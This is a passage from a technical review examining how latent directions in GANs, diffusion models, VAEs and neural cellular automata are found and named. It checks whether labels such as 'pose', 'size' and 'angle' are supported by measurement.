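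These names all came from looking at traversals. To test whether other people also saw meaningful changes, Shen and Zhou generated 2,000 images for each of five data sets and moved them along the top 50 directions of each layer group. They asked ten annotators how many directions obviously changed the content and how many were semantically meaningful. For cars, the results were 10/10 in the bottom layers, 16/22 in the middle layers and 22/34 in the top layers.

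The table's caption seems to have swapped the meanings of the two numbers. According to the caption, the first counts obvious changes and the second counts meaningful directions, but then at least 12 top-layer directions for cars would have been meaningful without obviously changing anything. More plausibly, 34 directions changed the picture obviously and 22 of those were meaningful.

On that reading, 401 of the 750 directions across the five data sets produced an obvious change, and 323 were meaningful. In the bottom layers, only 61 of 250 directions had an obvious effect, but annotators found 60 of those 61 meaningful. A direction could therefore be among the top 50 singular vectors and still produce no obvious change.

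The study did not compare its directions with random ones, and agreeing that a change is meaningful is weaker evidence than agreeing on its name. Ten people can agree that a car changed in a sensible way but disagree about whether to call the change "shape" or "model". The results also depend on which answers are offered and how they are counted. In *LatentCLR*, Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021) asked 100 people the same two questions about 32 directions that their method had found in BigGAN, and allowed "maybe" as an answer. They report that about 80 per cent of the directions were meaningful, which counts everything except a clear "no". On average, participants gave a clear "yes" to only 14.37 of the 32, or 45 per cent.

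### Directions learned from labels

A stricter test needs a way to measure each feature and a baseline for comparison, and both came from earlier work that used labels to find latent directions. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced InterFaceGAN, which generates faces from random codes, scores each face with an attribute predictor, and trains a linear classifier to separate, for example, the codes of smiling faces from the rest. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in the latent space becomes the "smile" direction.

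In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained the predictor on CelebA, a labelled collection of celebrity photographs, to recognise smiles, age, gender and eyeglasses, and to locate five points on the face from which they calculated pose. They then generated 500,000 faces, partly to get enough with glasses, because few generated faces wear them.

A flat boundary separated the clearest cases well, with accuracies from 95.6 per cent for eyeglasses to 100 per cent for pose. On 480,000 random faces, accuracy fell to between 75.3 per cent for age and 90.3 per cent for pose. Shen and colleagues found that edits worked well near the boundary, but that moving a code more than about five units from it produced a different person. Fewer than one random code in a million lies that far out, so edits this large show pictures that the generator would almost never make by itself.

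Labels also allow a correction that the SVD cannot make. Suppose that n₁ is the direction for one feature and n₂ the direction for another. Subtracting from n₁ the part that lies along n₂ gives

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂,

and moving along this new direction should change the first feature while leaving the second alone.

The bar decoder shows why. Log-size is 3z₁ + z₂, so a classifier trained to separate long bars from short ones would give the direction n₁ = (3, 1)/√10, and one trained on angle would give n₂ = (1, 3)/√10. Their dot product is 0.6, so moving along n₁ also turns the bar. Subtracting 0.6n₂ from n₁ leaves a multiple of (3, −1)/√10, the direction that changes only size, which the SVD could not return. However, this calculation requires measurements of length and angle, which SeFa was designed to avoid.

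### Scoring the faces

Shen and Zhou compared the two methods on PGGAN faces. They trained a similar predictor on CelebA, generated 2,000 faces, moved them along each direction, and recorded how much each score changed. The table below has a row for each direction and a column for each measured feature, with SeFa's result first and InterFaceGAN's in brackets.

| Direction named | Pose | Gender | Age | Eyeglasses | Smile |
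|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.51 (0.53) | −0.11 (−0.06) | −0.07 (−0.09) | 0.02 (−0.01) | 0.06 (0.05) |
| Gender | 0.02 (−0.02) | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.46 (0.20) | 0.09 (0.08) | −0.13 (−0.07) |
| Age | −0.07 (−0.03) | −0.25 (0.35) | 0.34 (0.50) | 0.10 (0.08) | 0.10 (−0.03) |
| Eyeglasses | 0.02 (−0.01) | 0.55 (0.37) | 0.46 (0.19) | 0.09 (0.24) | −0.13 (0.00) |
| Smile | 0.03 (−0.01) | −0.03 (−0.07) | 0.15 (0.03) | −0.16 (−0.01) | 0.42 (0.60) |

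The scores support the name "pose". SeFa's direction, which was calculated without any images, changed the pose score almost as much as the labelled one did (0.51 against 0.53), and it changed no other score by more than 0.11.

"Gender" is a poor name for this direction, which moved the gender score by 0.55 but also moved the age score by 0.46. The direction called "age" moved the age score by only 0.34. Someone who had measured only age could reasonably have called the "gender" direction "age", just as either name fitted v₁ in the bar decoder.

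SeFa produced no separate direction for eyeglasses. Its "eyeglasses" and "gender" rows are identical, so both names evidently refer to the same singular vector. Moving along that vector raised the eyeglasses score by only 0.09, while moving along the "smile" direction lowered it by 0.16. According to the paper's text, age and eyeglasses shared a direction, which matches the StyleGAN results in the earlier version but not this table.

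The labelled directions also mixed attributes. InterFaceGAN's eyeglasses direction changed gender by 0.37 and eyeglasses by only 0.24. InterFaceGAN also had an advantage in this test, because its directions had been fitted to the scores of a predictor built in the same way, and trained on the same photographs, as the one used to evaluate them. If both predictors had learned to associate glasses with older men, for instance, some of the entanglement in the table would come from the predictors rather than the pictures.

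SeFa could, however, find directions for which no predictor was available. Shen and Zhou show traversals that change hair colour, brightness and the style of a fringe, and hair style is hard to reduce to the yes-or-no label that InterFaceGAN requires. They report no scores for these examples, so the names given to SeFa's directions are hardest to check for the features where the method is most useful.

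### Weak features and correlated features

In the earlier version, Shen and Zhou took InterFaceGAN's direction for each feature as the ground truth and named the nearest singular vector after that feature. They measured nearness by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for perpendicular ones. The table also gives the matching vector's rank, counted from the largest singular value.

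| Feature | PGGAN: distance, rank | StyleGAN: distance, rank |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.04, 3rd | 0.13, 2nd |
| Gender | 0.16, 2nd | 0.64, 4th |
| Age | 0.45, 5th | 0.80, 7th |
| Eyeglasses | 0.52, 2nd | 0.65, 7th |
| Smile | 0.69, 21st | 0.65, 38th |

This procedure always produces a name, because every feature has a nearest singular vector, however far away it is. The smaller the angle between the feature's direction and that vector, the more credible the name. In PGGAN, the angle is 16 degrees for pose and 61 degrees for eyeglasses.

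By chance alone, the nearest of 512 random perpendicular directions in a 512-dimensional space typically has a cosine distance of about 0.86 from any given vector. Shen and Zhou also ran PCA on 500,000 of PGGAN's latent codes, which come from a normal distribution and so have no preferred directions, and the nearest components were at similar distances, from 0.83 to 0.90. The distance of 0.04 for pose is far below what chance would produce, but the 0.80 for age in StyleGAN is barely distinguishable from chance. The comparison is rough for StyleGAN, however, because its intermediate codes do not spread evenly in all directions.

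Shen and Zhou attribute the missing eyeglasses direction to the objective, which favors large changes, and glasses alter only a small part of a face. They say the same of smiles, which change little besides the mouth. This accounts well for the smile direction's ranks of 21st and 38th. Someone who inspected only the first ten traversals would have missed the smile direction, even if smiles were their main interest.

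This explanation does not fully account for the eyeglasses. The search covered all the singular vectors, so a weak feature with its own vector should have closely matched one far down the list. Instead, the best match for eyeglasses was the second vector, at 61 degrees, which means the labelled direction was spread over several singular vectors. One reason could be that many of the smaller singular values are close together, which would make their vectors arbitrary mixtures and likely split a weak feature among them.

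Correlations in the training data can also make one direction change several features. Older people wear glasses more often, and a generator trained to match photographs of faces has to reproduce this. The bar decoder has a similar correlation. If its codes come from a standard normal distribution, log-size and angle have a correlation of 0.6, because each latent number contributes to both. The two features change most when they increase together, so the SVD's first direction makes the bar longer and turns it further, while its second makes the bar longer but turns it back. If the features were age and glasses instead, the first direction would age a face while adding glasses. That direction correctly reflects the correlation, but a user who wants to add glasses to a young face needs one that adds them without aging it.

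The failure also depended on the generator. Shen and Zhou showed an eyeglasses direction in StyleGAN and used it to remove glasses from real photographs, after finding latent codes that reproduced the photographs. That direction was the seventh vector in the distance table, where it was also the nearest match for age. Changing the glasses with this vector may therefore also make the person look younger.

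### GANSpace: where the codes spread

In *GANSpace*, a few months before SeFa, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found latent directions without labels by drawing a million random codes, running them through the early part of a generator, and applying PCA to the results. Their method measures how widely the generator's internal signals spread along each direction, whereas SeFa measures how strongly a layer responds to it.

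In BigGAN, these two questions nearly coincide. Härkönen and colleagues applied PCA to the output of the first linear layer, y = Wz + b. If the entries of z are uncorrelated with variance 1, the covariance of y is

WWᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ,

so the principal components are the left singular vectors of W. An image's coordinate along a component u is then σ(v·z). To get back to the latent space, Härkönen and colleagues used linear regression to predict z from these coordinates, and with enough samples the regression returns v/σ. This is the right singular vector with a different length. For this one layer, sampling is a slow route to the SVD, and it took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. SeFa's directions for BigGAN can still differ, because it normalises the rows and includes the later layers.

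In StyleGAN, Härkönen and colleagues applied PCA to the intermediate codes w, whose spread depends on the eight layers that produce them. SeFa decomposes the matrices that act on w afterwards. The bar decoder with W = diag(3, 1) shows how the rankings can differ. If the latent number for log-size has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the one for angle has a standard deviation of 1, PCA ranks angle first because the codes vary most along that axis, while the SVD ranks size first because its gain is 3. In the drawn bars, log-size varies by 0.3 and angle by 1 radian, so PCA ranks the feature that varies most first. With W = diag(30, 1), PCA would still rank angle first, although log-size would now vary by 3. Ranking directions by how much they change the pictures therefore requires both the spread of the codes and the gain of the weights.

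GANSpace's directions often mixed features too. In StyleGAN2 faces, the first component controlled gender fairly cleanly, while the second combined head rotation with gender. Härkönen and colleagues applied the second only to the first three layers, which left a relatively pure rotation. If restricting the layers separates features along a PCA direction, then some of the separation of rotation, shape and colour in SeFa's cars probably comes from StyleGAN's layers controlling different features, and would appear with directions found in other ways.

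GANSpace also included the comparison with random directions that SeFa's user study lacked. For cat pictures, fixing the first eight PCA coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle roughly the same while the cat and background changed. Randomising the first eight and fixing the rest had the opposite effect. Using eight random directions instead of the first eight components did not produce this separation. This is good evidence that the leading components as a group capture pose, but it does not establish how to label any one of them.

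Several of their examples show entangled directions, which change two attributes together because those attributes were correlated in the training pictures. Making a car sportier also made the road more open, perhaps because advertisers photograph sports cars on open roads. Rotating a dog often opened its mouth. Other directions had names that were accurate only for some starting codes. A direction called "wrinkles" aged adults but had almost no effect on a child's face, and one called "makeup" did little to male faces. Adding αv shifts every code equally at the layer where it is added, but later layers can turn that shift into wrinkles on one face and no change on another. A name tested only on adults may therefore be wrong for children, which is why the procedure needs several starting codes.

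### SeFa against GANSpace

Shen and Zhou compared SeFa and GANSpace on StyleGAN faces. SeFa did better when they re-scored the edited pictures with an attribute predictor (0.38 against 0.33). They also had people judge which method changed a given feature more adequately, and these judges preferred SeFa in 59 per cent of 2,000 edits and GANSpace in 41 per cent. Image quality was about equal, as expected, since both methods move codes in the same generator. SeFa scored 7.36 and GANSpace 7.43 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, where lower is better.

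The 2,000 judgements were not quite independent, because each method contributes one direction per feature, and a direction that happens to work badly affects every edit made with it. The uncertainty in the 59 per cent figure is therefore larger than the two points or so that independent judgements would give, and the preference is evidence about only a few directions in one generator.

An outside test gave more mixed results. Yüksel and colleagues compared SeFa and GANSpace with their own method on StyleGAN2 faces, using 500 images for each feature. SeFa raised the age score from 0.27 to 0.38, slightly more than GANSpace, which raised it to 0.32. The two had similar effects on lipstick. Moving in the negative smile direction lowered the average smile score from 0.74 to 0.05 with GANSpace, but only to 0.50 with SeFa. This fits the low rank of smile among SeFa's directions, but it could also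 reflect the step size. Yüksel and colleagues used the step sizes that came with each method's software and warn that these are not directly comparable. They also scored only the feature each direction was supposed to change, so a direction that removed a smile and also aged the face would have scored as well as one that removed only the smile.

Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with a version of PGGAN trained from the start to have separate factors. The PGGAN version's pose direction also changed the hair colour, while SeFa's did not. The comparison consists of example pictures, and they could not show the same face for both methods because the two networks were trained separately.

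### From generators to diffusion models

These results date from 2020 and 2021, when GANs were the obvious networks to study. Later researchers applied SeFa to bone scans, retrained a generator to separate its singular vectors (Householder Projector), and decomposed the Jacobian of the whole generator instead of the weights of one layer. Meanwhile, diffusion models overtook GANs as the leading image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, rather than passing a single latent code once through a first layer, so it was not obvious which matrix to decompose.

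Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, chose the self-attention layers. In such a layer, each position in the picture has a list of features, and three matrices turn it into a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value reaches the first. The latent code is now the grid of features, written Z, with one row per position, and

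Q = ZW_Q, K = ZW_K, V = ZW_V.

Here V holds the values and is not the matrix of singular vectors. If S holds the attention weights, the layer's output is SV.

Anand and colleagues look for the direction n that changes this output the most when αn is added to the features at every position. The change has two parts, ΔS·V from the altered attention weights and S·ΔV from the altered values. To get a formula that contains only weights, they assume that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which they take to be roughly true while the picture is still mostly noise. They also drop the term in which the two parts interact. The expected squared change then becomes approximately

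α²nᵀ(W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VW_Vᵀ)n.

The editing directions are the eigenvectors of the matrix in the middle, ordered by eigenvalue. This is SeFa's calculation applied to a stack of three matrices.

The derivation is looser than SeFa's. In the matrix that Anand and colleagues finally decompose, the last term has become W_VᵀW_V, and the order of the factors affects which directions are found. W_Q multiplies the features from the right, so the change in the queries is proportional to nW_Q, and its squared length depends on W_QW_Qᵀ. Decomposing W_QᵀW_Q would give directions on the output side, unless the software stores its matrices transposed, as many libraries do. Even then, the three terms of the first formula cannot all be on the input side.

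Rescaling causes a problem here too, as it did with rows. Attention depends on queries and keys only through their dot products. Doubling every weight in W_Q and halving every weight in W_K leaves these products, and so every picture, unchanged. But it makes the first term four times as large and the second a quarter as large, which can change the eigenvectors. A calculation based on the product W_QW_Kᵀ would avoid this ambiguity.

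Directions can be useful even when their derivation is loose. Anand and colleagues tested theirs on diffusion models trained on faces, cats, cars and rooms. They added the direction only while between 80 and 50 per cent of the 1,000 denoising steps remained, because earlier work had found edits most effective before the picture's content has formed. They interpreted the leading face directions as age and gender, and later ones as changes to smaller regions. For cats, cars and rooms, the leading directions changed pose and shape.

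The researchers tested 15 directions on 100 faces, for 1,500 edits in all, and compared the results with those of four earlier methods. Pullback and LOCO-Edit use Jacobians, while Asyrp and NoiseCLR train extra components. Higher is better in every column except time.

| Method | Structural similarity | Pixel similarity (dB) | Identity | Match to intended edit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | 0.92 | 28.5 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 3 s |
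| Pullback | 0.90 | 26.8 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 80 s |
| Asyrp | 0.88 | 25.2 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 475 s |
| LOCO-Edit | 0.87 | 24.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 79 s |
| NoiseCLR | 0.85 | 23.9 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 1 day |

The clearest advantage is speed, as with SeFa. Anand and colleagues claim a 60 per cent saving in time, but going from 79 seconds to 3 saves 96 per cent, so the 60 per cent figure must come from another comparison or be a mistake.

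The first three quality scores compare the edited picture with the original, so a method can raise all of them by changing less. The fourth guards against this by using CLIP, a model that relates images to captions, to check whether the change matches a description of the intended edit. The paper's method has its largest lead over Pullback on this score, 0.75 to 0.65, which supports the claim that a direction called "age" changes age. None of the four scores shows whether that direction also changes gender, which was the problem with SeFa's faces. Testing this would require a table like Shen and Zhou's, which scores every direction on every feature.

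## Size and angle: bone scans, simulated growth and rotated objects

A direction labeled "size" or "angle" should be easier to check than one labeled "age" or "eyeglasses", because anyone can measure size and angle directly in an image. But Shen and Zhou named their car-rotation direction by looking at traversals, and the clearest later attempt to find both size and angle among a generator's singular vectors also relied on visual inspection.

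### Four directions in a wrist bone

In *Three-Dimensional Bone-Image Synthesis with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Angermann, Bereiter-Payr and colleagues (2024) trained generators on three-dimensional X-ray scans of the radius, a forearm bone, taken near the wrist. The bone has a dense outer shell, the cortical compartment, around a spongy interior of fine struts called trabeculae.

They built 3D versions of PGGAN and StyleGAN and applied SeFa to both. For PGGAN, they used the matrix of the first linear layer, which turns 512 latent numbers into about 10,000 features. For StyleGAN, they stacked the 15 matrices that turn the latent code into styles. The directions they describe come from the PGGAN version. They fitted latent codes to real scans, moved the codes by α = 4 along each of the top four right singular vectors, and described the results.

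| Direction | Reported change |
|---|---|
| v₁ | The shell's circumference shrinks |
| v₂ | The cortical compartment becomes much larger |
| v₃ | The bone rotates slightly |
| v₄ | The shell's circumference grows |

None of the four directions had much effect on the trabeculae. Angermann and colleagues suggest using the directions to make extra training data with larger bones, thicker or thinner shells, or rotated bones.

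The team assigned these names by eye and reports no measurement of circumference, thickness or angle. Two imaging experts rated how realistic 64 generated bones looked, but they did not assess what the directions changed. The team could easily have measured the mineral densities of the shell and the interior, which it uses elsewhere in the paper and which come directly from the grey levels of a scan. Comparing these densities before and after a step along v₁ would have tested the claim that v₁ changes the circumference and leaves the bone's other properties unchanged.

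The pictures are also weaker evidence than a traversal because they show only one step size in one direction. The difference images subtract the real scan from the altered bone, so they include any error the generator made in reproducing the scan. Subtracting the unaltered reconstruction would have isolated the effect of the step. The step is large as well. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, α = 4 moves an average code to a value that only about one random code in 32,000 would exceed.

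Two of the four directions, v₁ and v₄, seem to control the bone's circumference. The bone shrinks along v₁ and grows along v₄, but this difference means little because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and a step of −4 along v₁ might well have enlarged the bone. However, v₁ and v₄ are perpendicular, so they can't be the same direction with opposite signs. Either the generator has two ways to change circumference, or at least one of these directions also changes something that nobody noticed.

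To get enough training examples, Angermann and colleagues cut each of their 404 scans into four overlapping stacks of slices, rotated them by random angles of up to 10 degrees either way, and enlarged them by up to 15 per cent. The generator therefore had to learn rotation and magnification, whether or not they were related to anatomy. This makes "rotation" a more believable name for v₃ but "bone size" a less believable one for v₁, which could stand for a small bone, a low magnification, or a stack of slices taken further from the wrist, where the radius is narrower.

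Measuring the shell's thickness would help to separate these possibilities, because magnification thickens the shell in proportion to its circumference, while a naturally larger bone need not have a proportionally thicker shell. Since the team chose the magnifications, a more direct test would be to enlarge a scan by a known amount, such as 10 per cent, fit latent codes to the original and enlarged versions, and see whether the difference between the codes points along v₁, v₄ or some other direction.

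### Boxes, moments and landmarks

The simplest measure of size is the bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains the object. It works well as long as the object doesn't rotate. A bar 10 units long and 2 wide fits in a 10 × 2 box when it lies flat, but at 45 degrees it needs an 8.5 × 8.5 box. The area of the box rises from 20 to 72, although the bar stays the same size. A direction that only rotates the bar would therefore appear to make it taller.

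Image moments avoid this problem. Treat the object's pixels as a cloud of points and compute the variance of their horizontal positions, a, the variance of their vertical positions, b, and the covariance of the two, c. The object's area gives its size, and the angle of its long axis is θ, where

tan 2θ = 2c/(a − b).

For the flat bar, a is 8.33, b is 0.33 and c is 0, so θ is 0. For the bar at 45 degrees, a and b are both 4.33 and c is 4, so 2θ is 90 degrees and θ is 45. The area is 20 in both cases.

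The long axis is the leading eigenvector of the matrix [[a, c], [c, b]], so it has the same weakness as a singular vector. If the two eigenvalues are equal, as they are for a disc or a square, every axis is equally good and the angle is meaningless. *Introducing Anisotropic Minkowski Functionals and Quantitative Anisotropy Measures for Local Structure Analysis* (2020), a study of texture in medical images, scores how strongly the structure around each pixel favours one direction, from 0 for no preference to 1 for a perfect one. It assigns no direction to pixels that score below 0.03. A study of latent directions could similarly leave out objects that are too round to have an angle. These moments also can't distinguish an object from the same object upside down, because an axis has no front or back.

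Landmarks can. Mark matching points on the object before and after the step, such as the corners of a car's windows, and find the enlargement and rotation that best carry the first set onto the second. In two dimensions, this takes one line. Write each point (x, y) as the complex number x + iy, measured from the centre of its set, with p for the points before the step and q for those after. The best fit multiplies every p by

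c = Σ p̄q / Σ |p|²,

where p̄ is the complex conjugate of p. The length of c is the enlargement and its angle is the rotation. What remains, q − cp, is the change that neither accounts for. If a step widens a square by 20 per cent and leaves its height alone, the fit reports a 10 per cent enlargement, no rotation and a leftover error at every corner. That leftover is worth reporting, since it shows that "size" is only part of the change.

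*Generative tissue modeling for customized biomechanical analysis* trains a VAE to model the thigh bone with six latent numbers and varies each one separately. These are latent axes rather than singular vectors, but naming them poses the same problem. The paper calls the first number "overall size" and measures its effect. Moving it from three standard deviations below the average to three above made the bone 83.4 mm longer (23 per cent), 28.1 mm wider from side to side (31 per cent) and 14.8 mm deeper from front to back (22 per cent).

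A pure change of size would have given three equal percentages. "Size" is a fair name for this direction, but the bone also becomes somewhat broader for its length. Anyone who wants to enlarge a bone without changing its proportions can tell from the percentages how far this direction departs from uniform scaling. For another latent number, called "bending curvature", they fitted a curve to the centre line of the shaft and measured how sharply it bent.

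Beetz, Banerjee and Grau (2022), in *Multi-Domain Variational Autoencoders for Combined Modeling of MRI-Based Biventricular Anatomy*, named latent numbers by eye in a model that produces a heart's shape together with its electrical trace. One number changed the heart's overall size, and another tilted the plane at its base. The "size" number also changed the height and width of the trace's main spike, and the "tilt" number made two smaller waves taller, which someone looking only at the shapes would have missed. These may be real correlations, with larger hearts producing different traces, but "size" is still an incomplete description of what the number does. As in the bone study, the team had a suitable measurement, because it had calculated the volumes of hundreds of generated hearts to check that they were realistic. The paper does not report how volume changed along the "size" direction.

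### A channel trained to change width

The directions described so far were named after they were found. In *On Growth and Form, and Function*, Hartl, Montero and colleagues (2026) instead chose a property, an object's width, and trained a direction to change it.

Hartl and colleagues used neural cellular automata, which grow a picture from a single live cell on a grid. Each cell holds 32 numbers, four of which set its colour and transparency. At every step, most cells update their numbers by passing them, along with those of their eight neighbours, through a small network that all cells share. After about a hundred steps, the grid shows an emoji. This system has no latent code to adjust, so they changed the network's weights instead.

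Their tool was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a trained network cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds a change βAB. In the simplest case, called rank one, A is a single column and B a single row. Dividing both by their lengths gives unit vectors u = A/‖A‖ and v = Bᵀ/‖B‖, and

βAB = β‖A‖‖B‖ uvᵀ.

This is one singular channel. If A and B have length 1, its gain is β, and otherwise the gain is proportional to β. A negative β reverses u, because singular values can't be negative. Changing β therefore scales the gain of one channel and keeps its input and output directions fixed, apart from this reversal.

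The added channel describes the change to the weights, and decomposing the adjusted matrix may not recover it. For example, adding a channel of gain 1 with u = v = (1, 0) to the bar decoder's W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] gives [[4, 1], [1, 3]], whose singular values are 4.62 and 2.38. The first singular vector now lies at 32 degrees to the first axis instead of 45, and neither singular vector is (1, 0).

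Hartl and colleagues trained one such change for width and another for height. Each has a channel in both of the network's layers, which takes 320 numbers, or 2.6 per cent as many as the network itself contains. They began with a network that grew a blue fish 37 pixels wide and 37 high, and trained the two changes together on 25 versions of that fish, covering every combination of widths and heights from 25, 31, 37, 43 and 49 pixels. For a target width s, they set

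β = β₀ log(s/37),

where β₀ is a constant. At the original width β is zero, and equal steps in β multiply the width by equal factors, as equal steps in log-size do for the bar decoder.

Hartl and colleagues then asked for widths and heights from 15 to 57 pixels, well beyond the training range, and grew each size 16 times because the updates are partly random. They scored each result by comparing it with a correctly resized emoji, using a measure of how differently an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. This is a demanding test of whether the name "width" fits, because a fish of the right width with a missing fin would also score badly. They report that the changes worked well at sizes outside the training range.

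The same two changes also resized emojis that had not been used to train them, including a lizard and a fire extinguisher, while largely preserving their details. This worked because Hartl and colleagues had first trained one shared base network together with separate adjustments for 120 emojis, so the hidden units had the same roles throughout. They would not expect the changes to carry over to a network trained from scratch, whose hidden units could be in a different order, so the name "width" applies only to networks built on the same base.

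Even a perfect "width" direction can change an object's angle. Hartl and colleagues noticed that stretching a slanted object in one direction also shears it. A line at 45 degrees across a square of 37 pixels drops to 37 degrees when the square is stretched to 49 pixels wide. The image moments would show a rotation, although the channel changed only the width, as it was trained to do.

The name is justified here because training rewarded the correct width and height in every example. This is good evidence that one channel per layer is enough to control width, but no evidence that an SVD of a trained network would find such a channel. Hartl and colleagues do not report decomposing the base weights to look for one.

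### Sizes found among 25,000 adapters

The same paper's second experiment began by finding the directions. Hartl and colleagues kept the base network fixed and trained about 25,000 adapters, one for each emoji in each of several artists' styles. Each adapter had rank 16, so it could use up to 16 channels per layer. They then used PCA to find the directions along which the adapters varied most.

Two adapters with the same product AB can have completely different factors A and B, as with the encoder and decoder of a linear autoencoder. PCA on the raw factors showed little structure. Putting the factors into a standard form with the SVD of AB helped, but PCA on the complete products worked best.

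The first component had a correlation of −0.71 with the width of the emojis' bounding boxes, and the second a correlation of −0.73 with their height. The minus signs are arbitrary. The opposite pairings had correlations of only 0.07 and 0.08, so the two components separate width from height well. But the first component accounts for only about half the variation in width, and a correlation alone doesn't show that moving along a component will change the image. To test this, Hartl and colleagues added each component to the weights of a network that grew a cowboy hat. The first made the hat narrower, and the second made it shorter.

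Both components also changed the hat's brightness, unlike the trained width and height changes. Bounding boxes would not have revealed this. A direction can correlate with width, change width when someone moves along it, and still change other properties too.

The two sets of directions were also nearly perpendicular. The cosine between each component and the corresponding trained change was about 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, yet both changed the same dimension of the emoji. Hartl and colleagues conclude that the network can produce the same visible result in several different ways. If so, calling a direction "the width direction" is an overstatement even when the measurements are good, because another direction may also change the width, with different side effects.

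They found a similar side effect when they subtracted the average adapter of all other styles from that of OpenMoji, a set of emojis with black outlines. Adding the difference to another emoji's weights gave the emoji a black outline but also made it smaller. The "style" direction had picked up the average size of OpenMoji's drawings, which is the same problem as with age and glasses in faces.

### Why an angle leaves the line

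Angle is harder than size to capture with a single straight direction, because an object that keeps turning eventually returns to its starting orientation.

Suppose an encoder gives each orientation θ of an object one latent number, f(θ), and gives similar pictures similar numbers. The difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) changes sign after half a turn, because its two terms swap places, so it must be zero at some orientation along the way. That orientation and its opposite have the same latent number, so a decoder can't reconstruct both from it. Covering a full turn therefore takes at least two latent numbers. The natural choice is (cos θ, sin θ), which moves around a circle as the object turns.

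A generator without an encoder can avoid this. In the bar decoder, the bar's angle is proportional to the code, so a long enough traversal rotates the bar through more than one full turn. But many codes then give the same picture, and the measured angle repeats as α increases.

A straight line through a circular code behaves differently. Suppose an object starts at angle 0, where its code is (1, 0), and we add a step α along (0, 1). If the decoder draws the angle at which the code points, the object turns by 27 degrees at α = 0.5, by 45 degrees at α = 1 and by 76 degrees at α = 4, but it never reaches 90. The code also gets longer, to more than 4 at α = 4. Every code in training had length 1, so the decoder may also change the object's size, contrast or shape. For turns of up to 10 degrees, the line and the circle differ by only about one per cent, which is why a straight direction could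 rotate bones that were never more than slightly tilted.

The effect of a step also depends on the object's starting angle. An upside-down object has the code (−1, 0), so the same step along (0, 1) turns it the other way. In general, a small step turns an object that starts at angle θ by about cos θ radians per unit of α, so an object that starts at 90 degrees hardly turns.

Describing the rotation of a real picture takes more than one circle. *Fourier-Bessel rotational invariant eigenimages* (2012) describes the components PCA finds when the data include every rotated copy of every image. Each component is a pattern that repeats a whole number of times, k, around the centre of the picture. *Steerable ePCA* (2018) states that rotating an image by φ multiplies its coordinate for a pattern with k repeats by e^(−ikφ), so the coordinate moves around a circle k times for every full turn of the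 image.

Turning a picture therefore moves its code around many circles at different speeds. The two axes of each circle have equal variance, because turning the pattern converts one into the other, so PCA doesn't determine a unique pair of axes. In a linear autoencoder trained on such images, no single principal component would represent angle.

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) trains an autoencoder with 32 latent numbers on images of galaxies and decodes each number separately. Some numbers produce elongated galaxies, each at its own fixed tilt, and others produce rounder ones. Orientation is therefore spread over several latent numbers. According to the book, a latent number need not match a physical property.

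*SpecXAI* (2023) trained an autoencoder to reproduce white squares that differed only in their angle, which was chosen at random. The network used ReLU and had no offsets, so for any one image it acts as a single matrix, which can be decomposed into singular vectors. Almost all of the reconstruction came from two of these vectors, and the second alone looked sufficient to draw the square. They describe the square at its current angle. A square at a different angle can switch different units on and off, which gives a different matrix with different singular vectors. The leading singular vector therefore did not represent angle, even though angle was all that varied in the training images.

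Stovold (2023), in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, compared size and angle directly. He trained a cellular automaton to grow a small heart when one number in the starting cell was 0 and a large heart when it was 1. Given 0.5, it grew a medium heart, a size it had not been trained on. He then trained another automaton to grow an upright heart at 0 and an upside-down one at 1. At 0.5, it failed to grow anything halfway between.

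The network seems to have learned two separate hearts instead of a way to turn one into the other. Part of the reason may be that a half turn has no obvious halfway point, since the heart could go round either way and the midpoint between the codes (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), which has no angle. That can't be the whole explanation, because Stovold found similar behaviour with turns of 90 and 270 degrees, where one way round is clearly shorter.

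### Clockwise faces and anticlockwise cars

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, found that the same latent shift rotated different objects in opposite directions. They used recordings of brain cells in two macaques looking at pictures of faces, cars, fruit and other objects. A VAE compressed the recordings into 24 latent numbers in four groups of six. They trained the first group with the objects' rotation angles as labels. They then added the same amount to all six numbers in that group and used a diffusion model to draw a picture matching the shifted code.

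The shift rotated every object shown without changing its type, but it turned a face clockwise and a car anticlockwise. A strawberry and a table also turned in opposite directions. These rotations were judged by eye, and no measured angles are reported.

These directions are latent dimensions trained with labels, not singular vectors of a weight matrix, so the result doesn't show how often singular vectors behave this way. It does show that the label "angle" can correctly describe what changes without predicting which way an object will turn. A sign convention, which seemed enough to handle the arbitrary sign of a singular vector earlier, would not help here, because reversing the direction makes the car turn clockwise but the face turn anticlockwise.

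Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the codes for different poses lie on a doughnut-shaped surface, with cars and tables on one side and faces and strawberries on the other, so the same push moves the two groups around it in opposite directions. But a circle would be enough to produce the effect, as the example with the codes (1, 0) and (−1, 0) shows. In that case, the difference could come from each object's starting pose rather than from the kind of object. Their examples show only one starting picture for each of the four objects, so they can't separate the two explanations. Starting from the same car in a dozen poses would separate them. If the car turned clockwise from some of those poses, the kind of object could not be the whole reason.

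Pose also changed outside the group named after it. In the third group, which had no labels, changing the first two numbers altered a face's orientation and gaze. The same change made a strawberry's surface smoother and altered the lighting. Someone who tested only faces might have called this a pose direction too.

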